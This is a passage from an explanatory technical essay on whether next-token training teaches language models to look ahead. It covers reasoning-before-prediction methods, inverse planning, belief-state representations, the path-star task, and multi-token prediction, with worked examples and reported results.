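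They then tested whether the content of the imagined continuations mattered by making it nearly random when they evaluated the trained models. Performance fell quickly on inflection but only slightly on the formulas and the missing letters. Du and colleagues suggest that in these last two tasks the network may have used the extra positions for more computation, without making much use of the tokens there. If so, only the inflection result supports lookahead as such. This is surprising for the formulas, since they are the task where theory gives the clearest reason to look ahead.

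The comparison with ordinary models has a similar weakness. Du and colleagues matched the models by number of layers, but lookahead made their implementation 60 times slower, so the lookahead models did far more computation for each prediction. A better control would be a model trained from the start with meaningless extra tokens, to show how much of the gain remained.

One proposed way to make the method faster is to train an ordinary transformer on a large amount of text generated by the lookahead model. The transformer would then store results that the other model had obtained by looking ahead. Training on human text may have a similar effect, because a network can learn what planned sentences look like without repeating the writer's planning.

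### Reasoning before each predicted token

Other researchers let the model write out some reasoning before it predicts. This reasoning provides the intermediate symbols that Lin and colleagues showed can add power, and it gives the model more computation for difficult tokens. An ordinary transformer makes a single pass through its layers for every token, however difficult, and *Thinking into the Future* sets out to address this limitation, among others.

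Quiet-STaR, a method that Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a model to generate a short hidden thought at each position in ordinary text and rewards thoughts that make the true continuation more probable. The reward covers several of the following tokens, so the objective partly trains lookahead directly. An improvement would therefore not show that reasoning helps predict the next token alone.

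In *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) reward a model only for correctly predicting what comes next. For each piece of preceding text, the model writes eight separate chains of reasoning, each ending in a guess that earns 1 if it matches the true text and 0 otherwise. In one of the paper's examples, the model compares possible continuations in writing, considering whether "we can go over some" will continue with "examples", "steps" or "methods".

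They started with a 14-billion-parameter model already trained to reason, and used 4,428 competition mathematics problems with solutions. They removed tokens that were easy to predict. The table gives the percentage of tokens in held-out problems that each model predicted correctly, grouped by how uncertain the original model was about them.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, predicting directly | 41.60 | 29.46 | 20.43 |
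| Original model, reasoning first | 3.31 | 1.66 | 1.41 |
| After the new training, reasoning first | 45.11 | 33.56 | 23.75 |

Before it was trained on this task, the model predicted far worse with reasoning than without it. After training, its accuracy with reasoning was 3.3 to 4.1 percentage points higher than with direct prediction. Some of this gain may come from training on similar mathematical texts, because the comparison doesn't include a model that was given further ordinary training on the same problems and then predicted directly.

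Accuracy is also a different measure from log loss. If the next token is A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, a model that always guesses A gets an average reward of 0.6, while one that guesses A and B in their true proportions gets only 0.52. The reward favours guessing the most likely token, so a higher reward doesn't show that the model assigns better probabilities to the alternatives.

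*RLP* (Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward closer to the question. The model writes a thought and then predicts the next token, while a slightly older, averaged copy of the model predicts the same token without the thought. The reward is the logarithm of the probability the model gives the true token, minus the logarithm of the probability the copy gives it. If the copy gives the token a probability of 1/4, the reward is one bit when the model gives it 1/2 and minus one bit when the model gives it 1/8. On average, the reward equals the reduction in log loss compared with the copy.

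This allows a direct test of the no-information argument. The model writes its thought before it sees the true token, so the thought can depend only on the history and random sampling. If the copy already had the true conditional distribution, no thought could earn a positive reward on average. A positive average reward on new text would therefore mean that the copy's quick prediction is not the true conditional and that extra computation brings the prediction closer to it. That computation need not involve later tokens, because a thought could also help by working out what the text so far means.

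Hatamizadeh and colleagues mainly report scores on mathematics and science benchmarks, not log loss on new text. A model with 1.7 billion parameters averaged 36.0 per cent after their training, 30.9 per cent after ordinary training on the same tokens, and 30.3 per cent with neither. They report that the advantage remained when the ordinary model received 35 times as much data to equalize the computation, which makes it harder to attribute the gain to a larger training budget. But the benchmarks favour models that are good at writing out their reasoning, a skill that this training exercises directly, so a higher score doesn't measure how much the thoughts improved the prediction of ordinary text.

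## Looking ahead in order to explain the text so far

The next token often depends on why the writer chose the earlier ones. The commenter who argued in 2019 that looking ahead adds no information made an exception for a system that searches for good explanations of its history. The commenter suggested that considering plausible futures might help such a system, but didn't say how. Looking ahead helps most clearly when the explanation is itself a plan, because checking a plan against the text means working out where the plan leads.

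### Prediction as a sum over explanations

Write e for a possible explanation of the history h. The probability of the next token x is then

P(x | h) = Σ_e P(e | h) P(x | h, e).

A predictor can judge how probable each explanation of the text so far is, then average the predictions that follow from them, weighted by those probabilities. Let h be the text so far and e an explanation of it. By Bayes' rule, P(e | h) is proportional to P(e) × P(h | e), the probability of the explanation before reading the text times the probability that it would produce this text.

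Many explanations of a text require no lookahead. A predictor can detect that a text is in French, or that its writer is angry, without predicting how the text will end. Explanations that involve a plan do require lookahead. Suppose a text describes a maze with two exits, A and B, and then records a walker's steps, one token per step. The walker chose one of the exits with equal probability before setting out. Each junction offers two ways to go, and the walker takes the one on the shortest route to the chosen exit with probability 0.9. The first two steps are on the shortest route to A but not the shortest route to B.

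| Exit | Probability at the start | Probability of the two steps | Product | Probability after two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.405 | 0.988 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.012 |

If the routes to A and B diverge again at the next junction, the next step is towards A with probability 0.988 × 0.9 + 0.012 × 0.1, which is about 0.89.

In *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions*, Byrnes imagined a system that considers several hypotheses about what is going on in a file and where the file is heading, then predicts from the most coherent one instead of averaging over them. This would do little harm in the maze, because a system that settled on A would give the next step a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.89. It does more harm when the history leaves real doubt. If A had a probability of only 0.6, the right prediction would be 0.58, and a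 system that still gave 0.9 would have an average log loss of 1.48 bits instead of 0.98.

### Finding the routes a walker could have taken

So far we have assumed that the predictor already has the shortest routes. In a new maze it has to compute them, which requires looking ahead. To calculate how likely the first step was for a walker heading to B, the predictor needs the shortest route to B, including parts that the walker hasn't reached and may never reach.

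The important route may even be one the walker didn't take. Suppose the walker's first step leads around a wall, with both exits on the far side. If the wall is solid, the step fits both exits, and each keeps its probability of 0.5. If a gap in the wall gives a shorter way to B, the same step is evidence against B, and the probability of A rises to 0.9. A predictor that sees only the steps can't distinguish these cases.

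Cognitive scientists call this kind of reasoning inverse planning, because an observer works back from someone's actions to their goal, the reverse of what a planner does. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, tested whether people reason this way. Their formula for predicting someone's future actions is the sum above, with goals as the explanations. In one experiment, 16 people watched animations of a dot moving through a simple maze with three marked goals. The animation paused partway, and they rated how likely each goal was. When the dot had gone around a wall instead of through a gap that offered a shorter way to goal B, people rated goal A nearly twice as likely as B, even though the latest steps fitted both goals equally well.

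The best model in this experiment assumed that the dot usually takes efficient routes and occasionally changes its goal. Its predictions correlated at 0.97 with people's ratings, but a rule based only on the dot's latest step reached 0.96, because most of the paths had an obvious goal. The two approaches differed more on a harder task, in which another 23 people watched up to four complete journeys and predicted which of two routes the same traveller would take from a new starting point. If every journey had included a detour through the same square, people expected another detour. An inverse planning model that allowed for intermediate stops correlated at 0.96 with their answers, compared with 0.54 for an extended version of the latest-step rule.

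If text is similar to these experiments, a network could predict most of it well with shortcuts and would gain from a fuller explanation only in a minority of cases. But the experiments don't show that route-finding is necessary even in those cases. Baker and colleagues built the latest-step rule as a special case of inverse planning in which the goal can change after every step, so the comparison mainly tests whether people use the whole path. The correlations are also with people's answers, which they might reach without calculating any routes.

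Predicting the text of chess games poses a similar problem. Suppose a player who is equally likely to be an expert or a beginner gives up a queen. If the move forces checkmate, an expert might play it with probability 0.9 and a beginner with probability 0.1, so the probability that the player is an expert rises to 0.9. If the move simply loses the queen, the probabilities might be 0.001 for an expert and 0.01 for a beginner, so the probability that the player is an expert falls to about 0.09. The predictor has to distinguish these cases to estimate the player's skill and so predict their later moves. It could do this by searching a few moves ahead, or by recognising the pattern from games in its training data, just as a network can store other results of planning.

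A predictor also has to come up with explanations worth checking. Baker and colleagues point out that an explanation with enough intermediate goals can fit any path. Their model gives complicated goals a lower prior probability, so an intermediate stop becomes the more probable explanation only if a detour is large or recurs. Searching through possible explanations counts as looking ahead only if the explanations concern later tokens, as plans do.

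### Whether imagined futures can support an explanation

A predictor might also try to test its explanations by imagining the rest of the walk. After the first two steps, the possibilities for the third are as follows.

| Imagined third step | Probability of that step | Probability of exit A if it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Towards A | 0.890 | 0.9986 |
| Towards B | 0.110 | 0.9000 |

The average probability of A, weighted by the probability of each step, is 0.988, exactly what it was before. Conservation of expected evidence applies here to the explanation, as it did earlier to the next token. If the predictor treated imagined steps as real, three steps towards A would raise the odds of A from 81:1 to 59,049:1, even though the walker hadn't moved.

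Looking ahead can therefore help the predictor explain the text so far only through computation. When the predictor finds the gap in the wall, it corrects its estimate of how likely the observed step was under each explanation, which raises the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.9 without any new text.

Sometimes the history also contains information about the ending. Suppose the text begins by saying that the walker got out in six steps, and the shortest route to B takes nine. A predictor that works out the length of both routes can rule out B before the walker moves. It is right to reject an explanation because of where it leads in this case, since the text has already indicated where the walk ends. Titles and summaries can give the same kind of information in ordinary text.

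This differs from Byrnes's solar cell example, in which a system wrongly lowers its estimate of "pyrite" because a strange article would follow. Byrnes described the general problem in an update to his post. Suppose we think that x is likely and y is unlikely, and then learn that x reliably causes y. We have to raise our estimate of y or lower our estimate of x. In the solar cell example we should raise our estimate of y, because our only reason for not expecting an article about pyrite was that we hadn't considered what would follow the answer "pyrite". In the maze we should lower our estimate of x, because the text rules out a walk of nine steps. Byrnes expected practical systems to choose correctly more often than chance, but not always, partly because a system may not know why it considers y unlikely.

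### Belief states

Nobody has a list of the correct explanations for ordinary text, so it is hard to check which ones a network represents. Researchers have therefore used artificial texts with known hidden causes. They generate these texts with a hidden Markov model, which moves at random between hidden states and emits a token with each move. The hidden Markov model's current state helps to explain its recent output. A reader can at best assign each hidden state a probability based on the tokens so far, and this set of probabilities is called a belief state.

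Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) give a simple example in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. A machine writes 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats this forever. A reader who starts at an unknown point and sees "01" can be sure that the random bit comes next. A reader who sees "10" can't tell whether the fixed 0 or the fixed 1 comes next, and both are equally likely. Both readers therefore give a probability of 0.5 that the next token is 0. But if it is 0, the reader who has now seen "010" knows that another 0 must follow, while the reader who has seen "100" knows that a 1 must follow.

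A predictor that kept only its probabilities for the next token would confuse these two histories and predict badly one step later. Shai and colleagues argue that next-token training could therefore lead a network to represent information about the distant future. They cite a theorem that a recurrent network, which carries forward only a summary of what it has read, needs this information to make the best possible prediction. They say the implication is much less obvious for transformers. A transformer can consult earlier positions again, so it doesn't have to fit everything into one summary.

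Shai and colleagues tested the idea on small transformers trained only to predict the next token. They recorded each network's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, and used linear regression to try to recover the correct belief states from them. One of their processes, called Mess3, has three hidden states, so we can draw each belief state as a point in a triangle where each corner stands for certainty about one state. The possible points form a fractal. Shai and colleagues found nearly the same fractal in a two-dimensional projection of the network's 64-dimensional activations. The fractal emerged gradually during training, and it disappeared when they shuffled which belief state went with which text.

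Mess3 can't show that a network represents more than its next prediction, because in that process the next-token probabilities contain the same information as the belief state. A better test is a process that generates two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. This process has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token probabilities. Shai and colleagues compared distances between the belief states they recovered from the network with distances between the true ones, and the match was close (an R² of 0.95, where 1 is perfect). The match with distances between next-token probabilities was much weaker, at 0.31. They could recover these belief states only by combining activations from all the layers. The last layer didn't represent them well, which makes sense because by that point a network can discard distinctions that don't affect the next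 token.

These networks were tiny, and the processes had only three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. Shai and colleagues also didn't test whether the networks used the belief states or updated them by Bayes' rule. Regression may also fail to find belief states in a network that predicts well. Someone has built a transformer by hand that solves the task with the third bit perfectly but doesn't represent the belief states in this linear form.

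### Belief states in larger models

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, looked for belief states in six open language models that hadn't been trained for the task. They gave each language model sequences of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models. They designed 30 of these processes themselves, so those 30 were unlikely to be in the training data. The language models had to work out both the process and its current state from the letters. Linear regression recovered the belief states, and the best R² for each combination of language model and process was between 0.83 and 0.99.

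They also edited the part of the activations that contained the belief state. Predictions stayed about as accurate as the untouched model's when the edit inserted an appropriate belief state, and became much worse when it inserted an unrelated one. This is evidence that the models use the information. However, they scored each edit by its effect on the next token's probabilities, which depend on the belief state. The edits could work even if the model didn't use anything else the belief state implies about later tokens.

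The models' predictions were less impressive than the belief states in their activations. For a typical process, the main model, Qwen3.5-9B, predicted about as well as a simple predictor that uses only the last three to five tokens. Balcells and colleagues had also chosen processes that the models could predict well. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) reports a similar result for a process with three hidden states. The regression recovered the belief state almost perfectly, but the pattern of points was visibly noisy, so it had captured the main shape but not all of the detail.

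Shai and colleagues had also pointed out that natural language has far too many possible hidden states for a network to give each its own dimension. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) describe a way around this, which is to keep a separate belief about each part of the hidden cause. If there are ten parts with three states each, separate beliefs take only 20 dimensions, while a belief about every combination takes 59,048. They trained transformers on sequences produced by two simple agents responding to each other, and recovered a separate belief state for each agent almost perfectly.

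Replacing the network's belief about one agent with one from a different sequence moved its predictions about 98 per cent of the way to the correct predictions for the new belief. This didn't work for every process tested. The paper also reports that merging distinct tokens can make separate beliefs inadequate, so the network needs more dimensions. That might matter for ordinary text, where a single word can reflect the plans of several characters as well as the author's.

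### Why tracking a hidden state is not search

A predictor can update a belief state without generating any continuations. It needs only how likely each hidden state was to produce the latest token and where the machine could have moved next. In the maze, once the routes are known, each step that fits only A multiplies the odds of A by nine. If the predictor stores the logarithm of the odds, it can add 3.17 bits each time. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) studies a task where this kind of running total is all an ideal predictor needs, and reports that small transformers track the evidence with a mechanism that works the same way across contexts.

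Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out how a small transformer does this for Mess3. Bayes' rule would normally update the belief one token at a time, but a transformer's attention mechanism, which combines information from different positions, handles all the earlier tokens in parallel. Each token adds a correction to the belief the network would have with no text. In one version of the process, a token's weight falls by 45 per cent for every position further back. A later part of the network then turns this sum into something close to the correct belief state, and no step involves comparing possible continuations.

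A belief state determines the probabilities of everything that may follow, but a network can have this information without having worked out what it implies. Shai and colleagues note that in chess the position on the board plays the role of the belief state, because it determines the probabilities of the future moves. (If the players' skill is unknown, the belief state has to include that too.) But someone can see where all the pieces are without noticing a checkmate in three moves. So recovering a belief state from a network is at most evidence of anticipation.

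The experiments also don't include a case where the predictor has a reason to search. A hidden Markov model has fixed probabilities for its tokens and its moves between states, so a network can learn them once and reuse them at every step. The agents in Ehrlich and colleagues' experiments also follow fixed probabilistic rules. But in a new maze, the probability that a walker heading for a given exit takes a particular step depends on routes the predictor hasn't yet found. A closer test would give a trained network a different maze each time and check whether opening a gap in a wall, while keeping the walker's steps the same, changes the network's estimate of which exit the walker is heading for. Even then, researchers would have to look inside the network to find out whether it had compared routes or used a shortcut.

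## The case that next-token training teaches lookahead badly

A network may fail to learn to look ahead even when it needs to do so to predict the next token well. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that teacher forcing can cause this failure. This training method gives the network the true preceding tokens at each step, which lets it predict most tokens without looking ahead, and the few that remain may not be enough to learn from. They tested this with the path-star task, where a network has to name the path from the centre of a star-shaped graph to a given end point.

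### One hard token and several easy ones

Here is a path-star graph with two arms. The centre is 3, and each arm has five nodes if we count the centre.

4 ← 6 ← 1 ← 8 ← **3** → 7 → 2 → 9 → 5

The network doesn't see this picture. It reads the links in random order, followed by the centre and the end point:

1→6, 7→2, 3→8, 9→5, 8→1, 3→7, 6→4, 2→9; centre 3, end point 4.

The right answer is 3, 8, 1, 6, 4. The numbers change at random between examples, so the network can predict the next number only from the links.

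| Node to predict | Path so far | How the network can find it |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | Two links start at 3, so it has to trace the path back from 4 |
| 1 | 3, 8 | One link starts at 8 |
| 6 | 3, 8, 1 | One link starts at 1 |
| 4 | 3, 8, 1, 6 | One link starts at 6 |

Under teacher forcing, the network's input always contains the true path so far. From the second step on, it can predict the next node by finding the link that starts at the latest node and copying the other end. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unintended cues.

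A network that has learned only the shortcut gives 8 and 7 a probability of 1/2 each. Its loss is one bit on the first step and zero after that. The ideal next-token predictor traces the path back from 4, gives 8 a probability of 1 and has zero loss throughout. Looking ahead therefore still lowers log loss in this task, and a network that guesses has failed to learn the right probabilities. The no-information argument doesn't cover this case, because it assumes a predictor that already has the right probabilities.

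### How the trained networks did

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained two networks from scratch, a small transformer called GPT-Mini and a recurrent network called Mamba. They also trained GPT-2 Large, a 36-layer OpenAI model that was already pretrained. For each graph size, they used 200,000 training examples and tested on new graphs of the same size. The table gives the percentage of paths each network got completely right.

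| Arms | Nodes per arm | Guessing | GPT-Mini | GPT-2 Large | Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 50 | 49.8 | 48.9 | 48.5 |
| 2 | 20 | 50 | 49.1 | 49.2 | 48.7 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 19.1 | 19.4 | 20.2 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 8.1 | 10.3 | 9.3 |
| 20 | 5 | 5 | 0.0 | 3.5 | 0.0 |

No network did meaningfully better than picking an arm at random, even though Bachmann and Nagarajan kept training until the networks fitted the training graphs (with 20 arms, the networks struggled to do even that). The networks had presumably memorised the first steps in those graphs without finding a method that works on new ones.

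To check for the shortcut, Bachmann and Nagarajan inserted a random neighbour of the centre as the first step. In our example, a network using the shortcut would read "3, 7" and continue with 2, 9, 5, even though the question asks for a path to 4. The networks followed the inserted arm to its end at least 95.9 per cent of the time on every graph size except the one with 20 arms.

The networks succeeded when they had to write the path backwards, as 4, 6, 1, 8, 3. Each step is then a single lookup, because only one link leads into each node. All three networks scored above 96 per cent with up to ten arms, and GPT-2 Large scored 99.9 per cent with 20. So they could learn to trace a path back from the end point if they could write down each node on the way, but not if they had to do all the tracing internally before writing the first node.

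### Why one token may not be enough to learn from

To find the 8, the network has to go from 4 to 6, from 6 to 1 and from 1 to 8. Suppose it could learn any of ten operations for each of these three stages, which makes 1,000 combinations, and only "find the node before this one" is right for each stage. If training scored each stage separately, the network would need to try at most 30 operations. But the loss on the first step depends only on the final answer, and a network with two stages right and one wrong ends up at an arbitrary node, so it gets no more credit than a network with all three wrong.

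Bachmann and Nagarajan prove that learning in this situation takes time exponential in the number of stages, under certain assumptions about the learner. Real training doesn't try combinations one after another, so this is a simplified picture. They acknowledge an exception for a network biased towards using the same operation at every stage, which would have only ten possibilities to consider.

Learning to trace the rest of the path back from the end point could have taught the network the stages it needs to find the 8, since the 6 is one lookup back and the 1 is two. But once the network has the shortcut, it predicts these nodes without any tracing, and they stop contributing to the loss.

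The first step is hard to learn even without the shortcut. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained GPT-2 Large to name only the first node, which left it nothing to copy, and its accuracy was still only 50.2 per cent with two arms of five nodes and 18.9 per cent with five arms. The shortcut therefore does harm because it lets the network predict the other tokens by copying, so they don't help teach it the first step, rather than because it interferes with learning that step, for example by drawing the network into a bad solution that it can't leave.

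Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that something similar happens with stories. In their example, Bob turns against his friend Alex and later reveals that he was a double agent. The author must have planned the reveal before writing the betrayal. A network trained with teacher forcing is given the betrayal before it predicts the reveal, so it can fit the reveal by simple deduction without learning why the betrayal was there. It might then write arbitrary twists and have to improvise explanations for them. They didn't test this, and they say it is unclear whether the failure extends to ordinary text.

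### Whether the shortcut is to blame

Later experiments confirmed the failure but cast doubt on the explanation. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models* (Frydenlund, 2024) found that a small transformer failed in all 11 training runs for each number of arms from two to five. When Frydenlund put the question before the graph and listed each arm's links together and in order, every run succeeded.

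That success may not mean much, because this arrangement always puts the right first step a fixed distance before the end point in the list, so the network can find it by counting back. Frydenlund (2025) points this out in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* and uses a better arrangement, which keeps each arm's links in order but mixes the arms together. Small transformers could learn this version too, so part of the difficulty comes from the random order of the links. A transformer of this kind can pass information only from earlier positions to later ones, so it needs different rules depending on whether 1→6 comes before or after 6→4.

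The later paper also generates new graphs throughout training, 100 million in all, which rules out memorising a fixed training set. The unmodified task was still unlearnable, even on nine-node graphs like the one above. But several small changes made it learnable while keeping teacher forcing and next-token prediction.

One change is to hide some of the true path. If a blank replaces the 8, the network can't use the shortcut to predict the 1 and has to trace back two links from 4. Another is to sometimes ask for a path through a node partway along the arm. If the question names 1 instead of 4, the network has to trace back only one link to find the 8. Mixing arms of different lengths in the training data also works, as does training on graphs whose arms branch and then testing on ordinary stars.

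All of these changes give the network shorter versions of the same problem, and Frydenlund considers this essential. Blocking the shortcut is not essential, because the network can still use it under one of the changes, where the question names a node partway along the arm. The details of the set-up also matter a great deal. Only 3 of 20 runs succeeded when Frydenlund tried that change with a fixed training set, 100 possible node numbers and the question after the graph, as in Bachmann and Nagarajan's experiments.

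Frydenlund also doubts that planning is the hard part. In one experiment, the network had to begin by listing each arm's first node together with its end point. This required following each arm from one end to the other, but not choosing one. Even so, only 4 of 80 runs learned the task. So the networks failed to learn a chain of lookups, which is little evidence about whether next-token training can teach search.

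*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) removed the shortcut in a different way, by using graphs that branch at every node before the end, so the latest node on the path never determines the next one. Next-token training began to work on these graphs, and improved with more data and larger models. But networks trained to predict several tokens at once did better in most settings, especially when data or model size was limited. The shortcut therefore can't explain the whole disadvantage of next-token training.

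Size and pretraining matter as well. *Looking beyond the next token* includes results for two of Meta's pretrained Llama models after ordinary next-token training on the task. The 1-billion-parameter model guessed on every size of graph. The 3-billion-parameter model solved graphs with two or five arms of five nodes perfectly, but guessed when there were 20 arms, or two arms of ten nodes. Bachmann and Nagarajan had allowed for successes like these, since a pretrained model may already have learned habits useful for path-finding.

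Frydenlund concludes that the general claim about next-token prediction is unfounded or at least extremely limited. Ordinary text may well contain the shorter problems that the path-star task lacks, because writers' plans range in length from a few words to several chapters. But none of Frydenlund's methods kept working as the graphs grew, and the largest had only five arms or 15 nodes per arm. According to Frydenlund, Saparov and colleagues (2025) had the same problem with more varied graphs. So next-token training can teach this kind of lookahead, but so far only over short distances.

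### Predicting without seeing the true path

Bachmann and Nagarajan also tried a simple lookahead objective called teacherless training, which Monea and colleagues had proposed in 2023 to speed up text generation. In the example, identical dummy tokens replace the path in the network's input. The network has to predict the whole path from the graph and the question alone, so it has no latest node to look up.

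| Arms | Nodes per arm | GPT-Mini | GPT-2 Large | Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.0 | 98.8 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.0 | 99.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.0 | 97.8 | 0.0 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

When it worked, it worked almost perfectly. In most cases, though, the networks couldn't fit the training data, because the whole task is hard without the easy tokens. These networks scored zero, worse than networks that learned the shortcut and guessed the first step.

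GPT-2 Large learned to predict the later nodes on the path before the earlier ones, as we would expect if it had learned to find the 6 from the 4, then the 1 from the 6, and so on. To name the 8 first, it must have already worked out the rest of the path, which takes substantial anticipation. With teacherless training, GPT-Mini also learned to add three-digit numbers from fewer examples than with ordinary training, though writing the digits of the answer in reverse helped more.

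### Multi-token prediction

Teacherless training hides the true text completely, whereas multi-token prediction still shows the network the true text but trains it to predict several upcoming tokens at each position. After reading 3, the network has to predict both 8 and 1. It then reads the true 8 and has to predict 1 and 6. In the version that Gloeckle and colleagues proposed in 2024, one shared network feeds several output layers, called heads, each of which predicts a token a different distance ahead.

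DeepSeek-V3, a large language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, uses a variant of multi-token prediction that makes the extra predictions in sequence. *Thinking into the Future* describes additional modules that reuse the network's final internal states to predict further tokens and are dropped when the model generates text. Huang and colleagues say that multi-token prediction has substantially improved results on mathematics and coding benchmarks. Because a model like DeepSeek-V3 is trained directly to predict later tokens, any lookahead inside it can't be attributed to next-token training alone.

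Huang and colleagues trained networks with separate heads for predicting the next token and later ones, but generated text using only the next-token head, so any benefit had to come from what the shared network had learned. On graphs with two arms of five nodes, accuracy with next-token training stayed at 50 per cent however much data they used. Training the network to predict one extra token raised accuracy to 100 per cent with half a million examples.

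They also tested networks on two other kinds of puzzle. In Countdown, a network has to combine given numbers to reach a target. In 3-SAT, it has to find an assignment that makes a logical formula true. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Tokens predicted at once | Countdown | 3-SAT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.3 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 60.4 | 28.2 |
| 3 | 63.2 | 69.5 |
| 4 | 62.1 | 63.1 |
| 5 | 62.8 | 82.8 |
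| 6 | 63.2 | 82.0 |
| 7 | 64.9 | 87.5 |

The gain is very large on 3-SAT and small on Countdown, and predicting more tokens doesn't always help. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) cautions that a network may do better on such tasks and still rely on shortcuts that ignore the underlying rules.

Huang and colleagues worked out how the extra prediction helps in the smallest case, two arms of three nodes. Suppose the links are 1→4, 4→7, 1→5 and 5→8, and the end point is 8. At the centre, the network has to predict both 5 and the token after it, 8. Predicting the 8 is easy because it appears in the question. Learning to copy it trains the network's first layer to fetch the end point. The second layer then only has to learn to find the node with a link to 8, which gives the 5.

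Under next-token training, fetching the 8 doesn't reduce the loss until the second layer can use it, and the second layer can't learn to use it until the first layer fetches it. Huang and colleagues prove that multi-token prediction leads a simplified two-layer transformer to learn the backward method. They also found similar attention patterns in an ordinary eight-layer transformer on graphs with five arms of five nodes. The network anticipates the end of the path but doesn't compare the arms, so this is again lookahead without search.

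### Why shared information counts twice

Information theory also gives a general reason why multi-token prediction encourages lookahead. Let X be the next token and Y the one after it. The entropy H(X) is the lowest average log loss that any predictor of X can achieve from the history, and H(Y | X) is the lowest for Y if the predictor can also see X. The mutual information I(X; Y) is how much seeing one token reduces the uncertainty about the other. So H(X) = H(X | Y) + I(X; Y), and H(Y) = H(Y | X) + I(X; Y).

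With teacher forcing, a next-token predictor sees X before it predicts Y. Its lowest possible loss on the two tokens is

H(X) + H(Y | X) = H(X | Y) + H(Y | X) + I(X; Y).

A network that has to predict both tokens from the same history doesn't see X when it predicts Y. Its lowest possible loss is

H(X) + H(Y) = H(X | Y) + H(Y | X) + 2 I(X; Y).

Suppose the text after "I bought" is "an orange" half the time, "a pear" a quarter of the time and "a banana" a quarter of the time.

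| Training | Loss on the article | Loss on the noun | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token, with the true article shown before the noun | 1 bit | 0.5 bits | 1.5 bits |
| Both tokens at once | 1 bit | 1.5 bits | 2.5 bits |

The one-bit difference is the mutual information between the two tokens, which here is the information about whether the fruit is an orange. A next-token predictor's loss counts that uncertainty once, at the article, because the article is already known when the model predicts the fruit, while the loss for a network that predicts both tokens at once counts it twice. The remaining half a bit, which separates pears from bananas, counts once in both cases.

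If nothing in the history indicates which fruit will be named, predicting both tokens only raises the lowest possible loss and teaches the network nothing. But if an earlier sentence settles whether the fruit is an orange, a network that learns to use this clue lowers its loss by one bit per example under next-token training and by two bits when it predicts both tokens. Over a long text, a network trained to predict both tokens predicts most tokens twice, once from one position back and once from two. Apart from the ends of the text, its lowest possible loss is twice that of next-token training plus the mutual information between each pair of neighbouring tokens.

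In the path-star graph with centre 3, a network that guesses the arm under next-token training has one bit of loss at the centre, from the choice between 8 and 7. If it must also predict the following node at that point, it has another bit of loss from the choice between 1 and 2, so tracing the path back from the end point saves two bits. But doubling the saving could hardly turn guessing into perfect accuracy by itself if the network can't find the tracing method. The extra target probably helps more by being easier to reach than by increasing the saving, since the 1 is two lookups back from the 4 and the 8 is three.

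The separate predictions are less suited to writing text. In the fruit example, a network that chose the two words independently would write "an pear" one time in eight. Huang and colleagues avoid this problem by generating one token at a time.

### Putting the future into the training text

*Looking beyond the next token* takes a different approach, which changes the text instead of the network. The method, called Trelawney, copies a later piece of a text to an earlier point and puts special markers around it. In the example, the path 3, 8, 1, 6, 4 might become

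3, [1, 6], 8, 1, 6, 4,

with the markers shown here as brackets. Training then continues with the ordinary next-token loss and teacher forcing. It is a small step towards any-order training, where a network learns to predict the tokens of a text in many different orders.

The inserted piece never includes the 8, so the network can't copy the hard step from it. To predict the inserted 1, the network has to trace back two links from the 4. If the inserted piece were only the 6, it would have to trace back one. The insertions therefore provide the kind of shorter problems that Frydenlund considers essential. Half of the training examples keep their original form, so the network also trains on writing the path in the usual way.

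The Llama model with 1 billion parameters had only guessed after ordinary training, but after training with the inserted pieces it solved every test graph with 2, 5 or 20 arms of five nodes, even when it wrote the path without an insertion. On graphs with two arms of ten nodes, its accuracy remained at about 50 per cent when it wrote the path directly, but rose to 91 per cent when it first wrote an inserted piece. The larger Llama model solved these longer graphs without writing one. Mamba still failed on graphs with 20 arms, with an accuracy of 4.9 per cent.

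On a second task, the model had to follow an algorithm that finds groups of mutually reachable nodes in a graph. On the largest graphs, accuracy rose from 27 per cent with ordinary training to 48 per cent with random insertions, and to 51 per cent when the model also wrote its own insertion.

The results on stories were mixed. The inserted text was a later sentence and how many sentences ahead it came. When a user specified such a sentence, GPT-4, acting as judge, chose stories from the model with the new training 76.5 per cent of the time over those from an ordinarily trained model prompted with examples. When no sentence was specified, it chose stories from the model with the new training only 40 per cent of the time. The training made stories easier to direct, but there is no sign that it made the model better at planning a story by itself. These were also very simple children's stories,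 so they don't really test Bachmann and Nagarajan's conjecture about plot twists.

The method needs no new architecture, but someone has to decide what to copy and where to put it. That choice is easy in a path-star graph, where the hard step is known in advance, but much less clear in ordinary text. The model also has to generate extra tokens for each insertion.

### Latent lookahead

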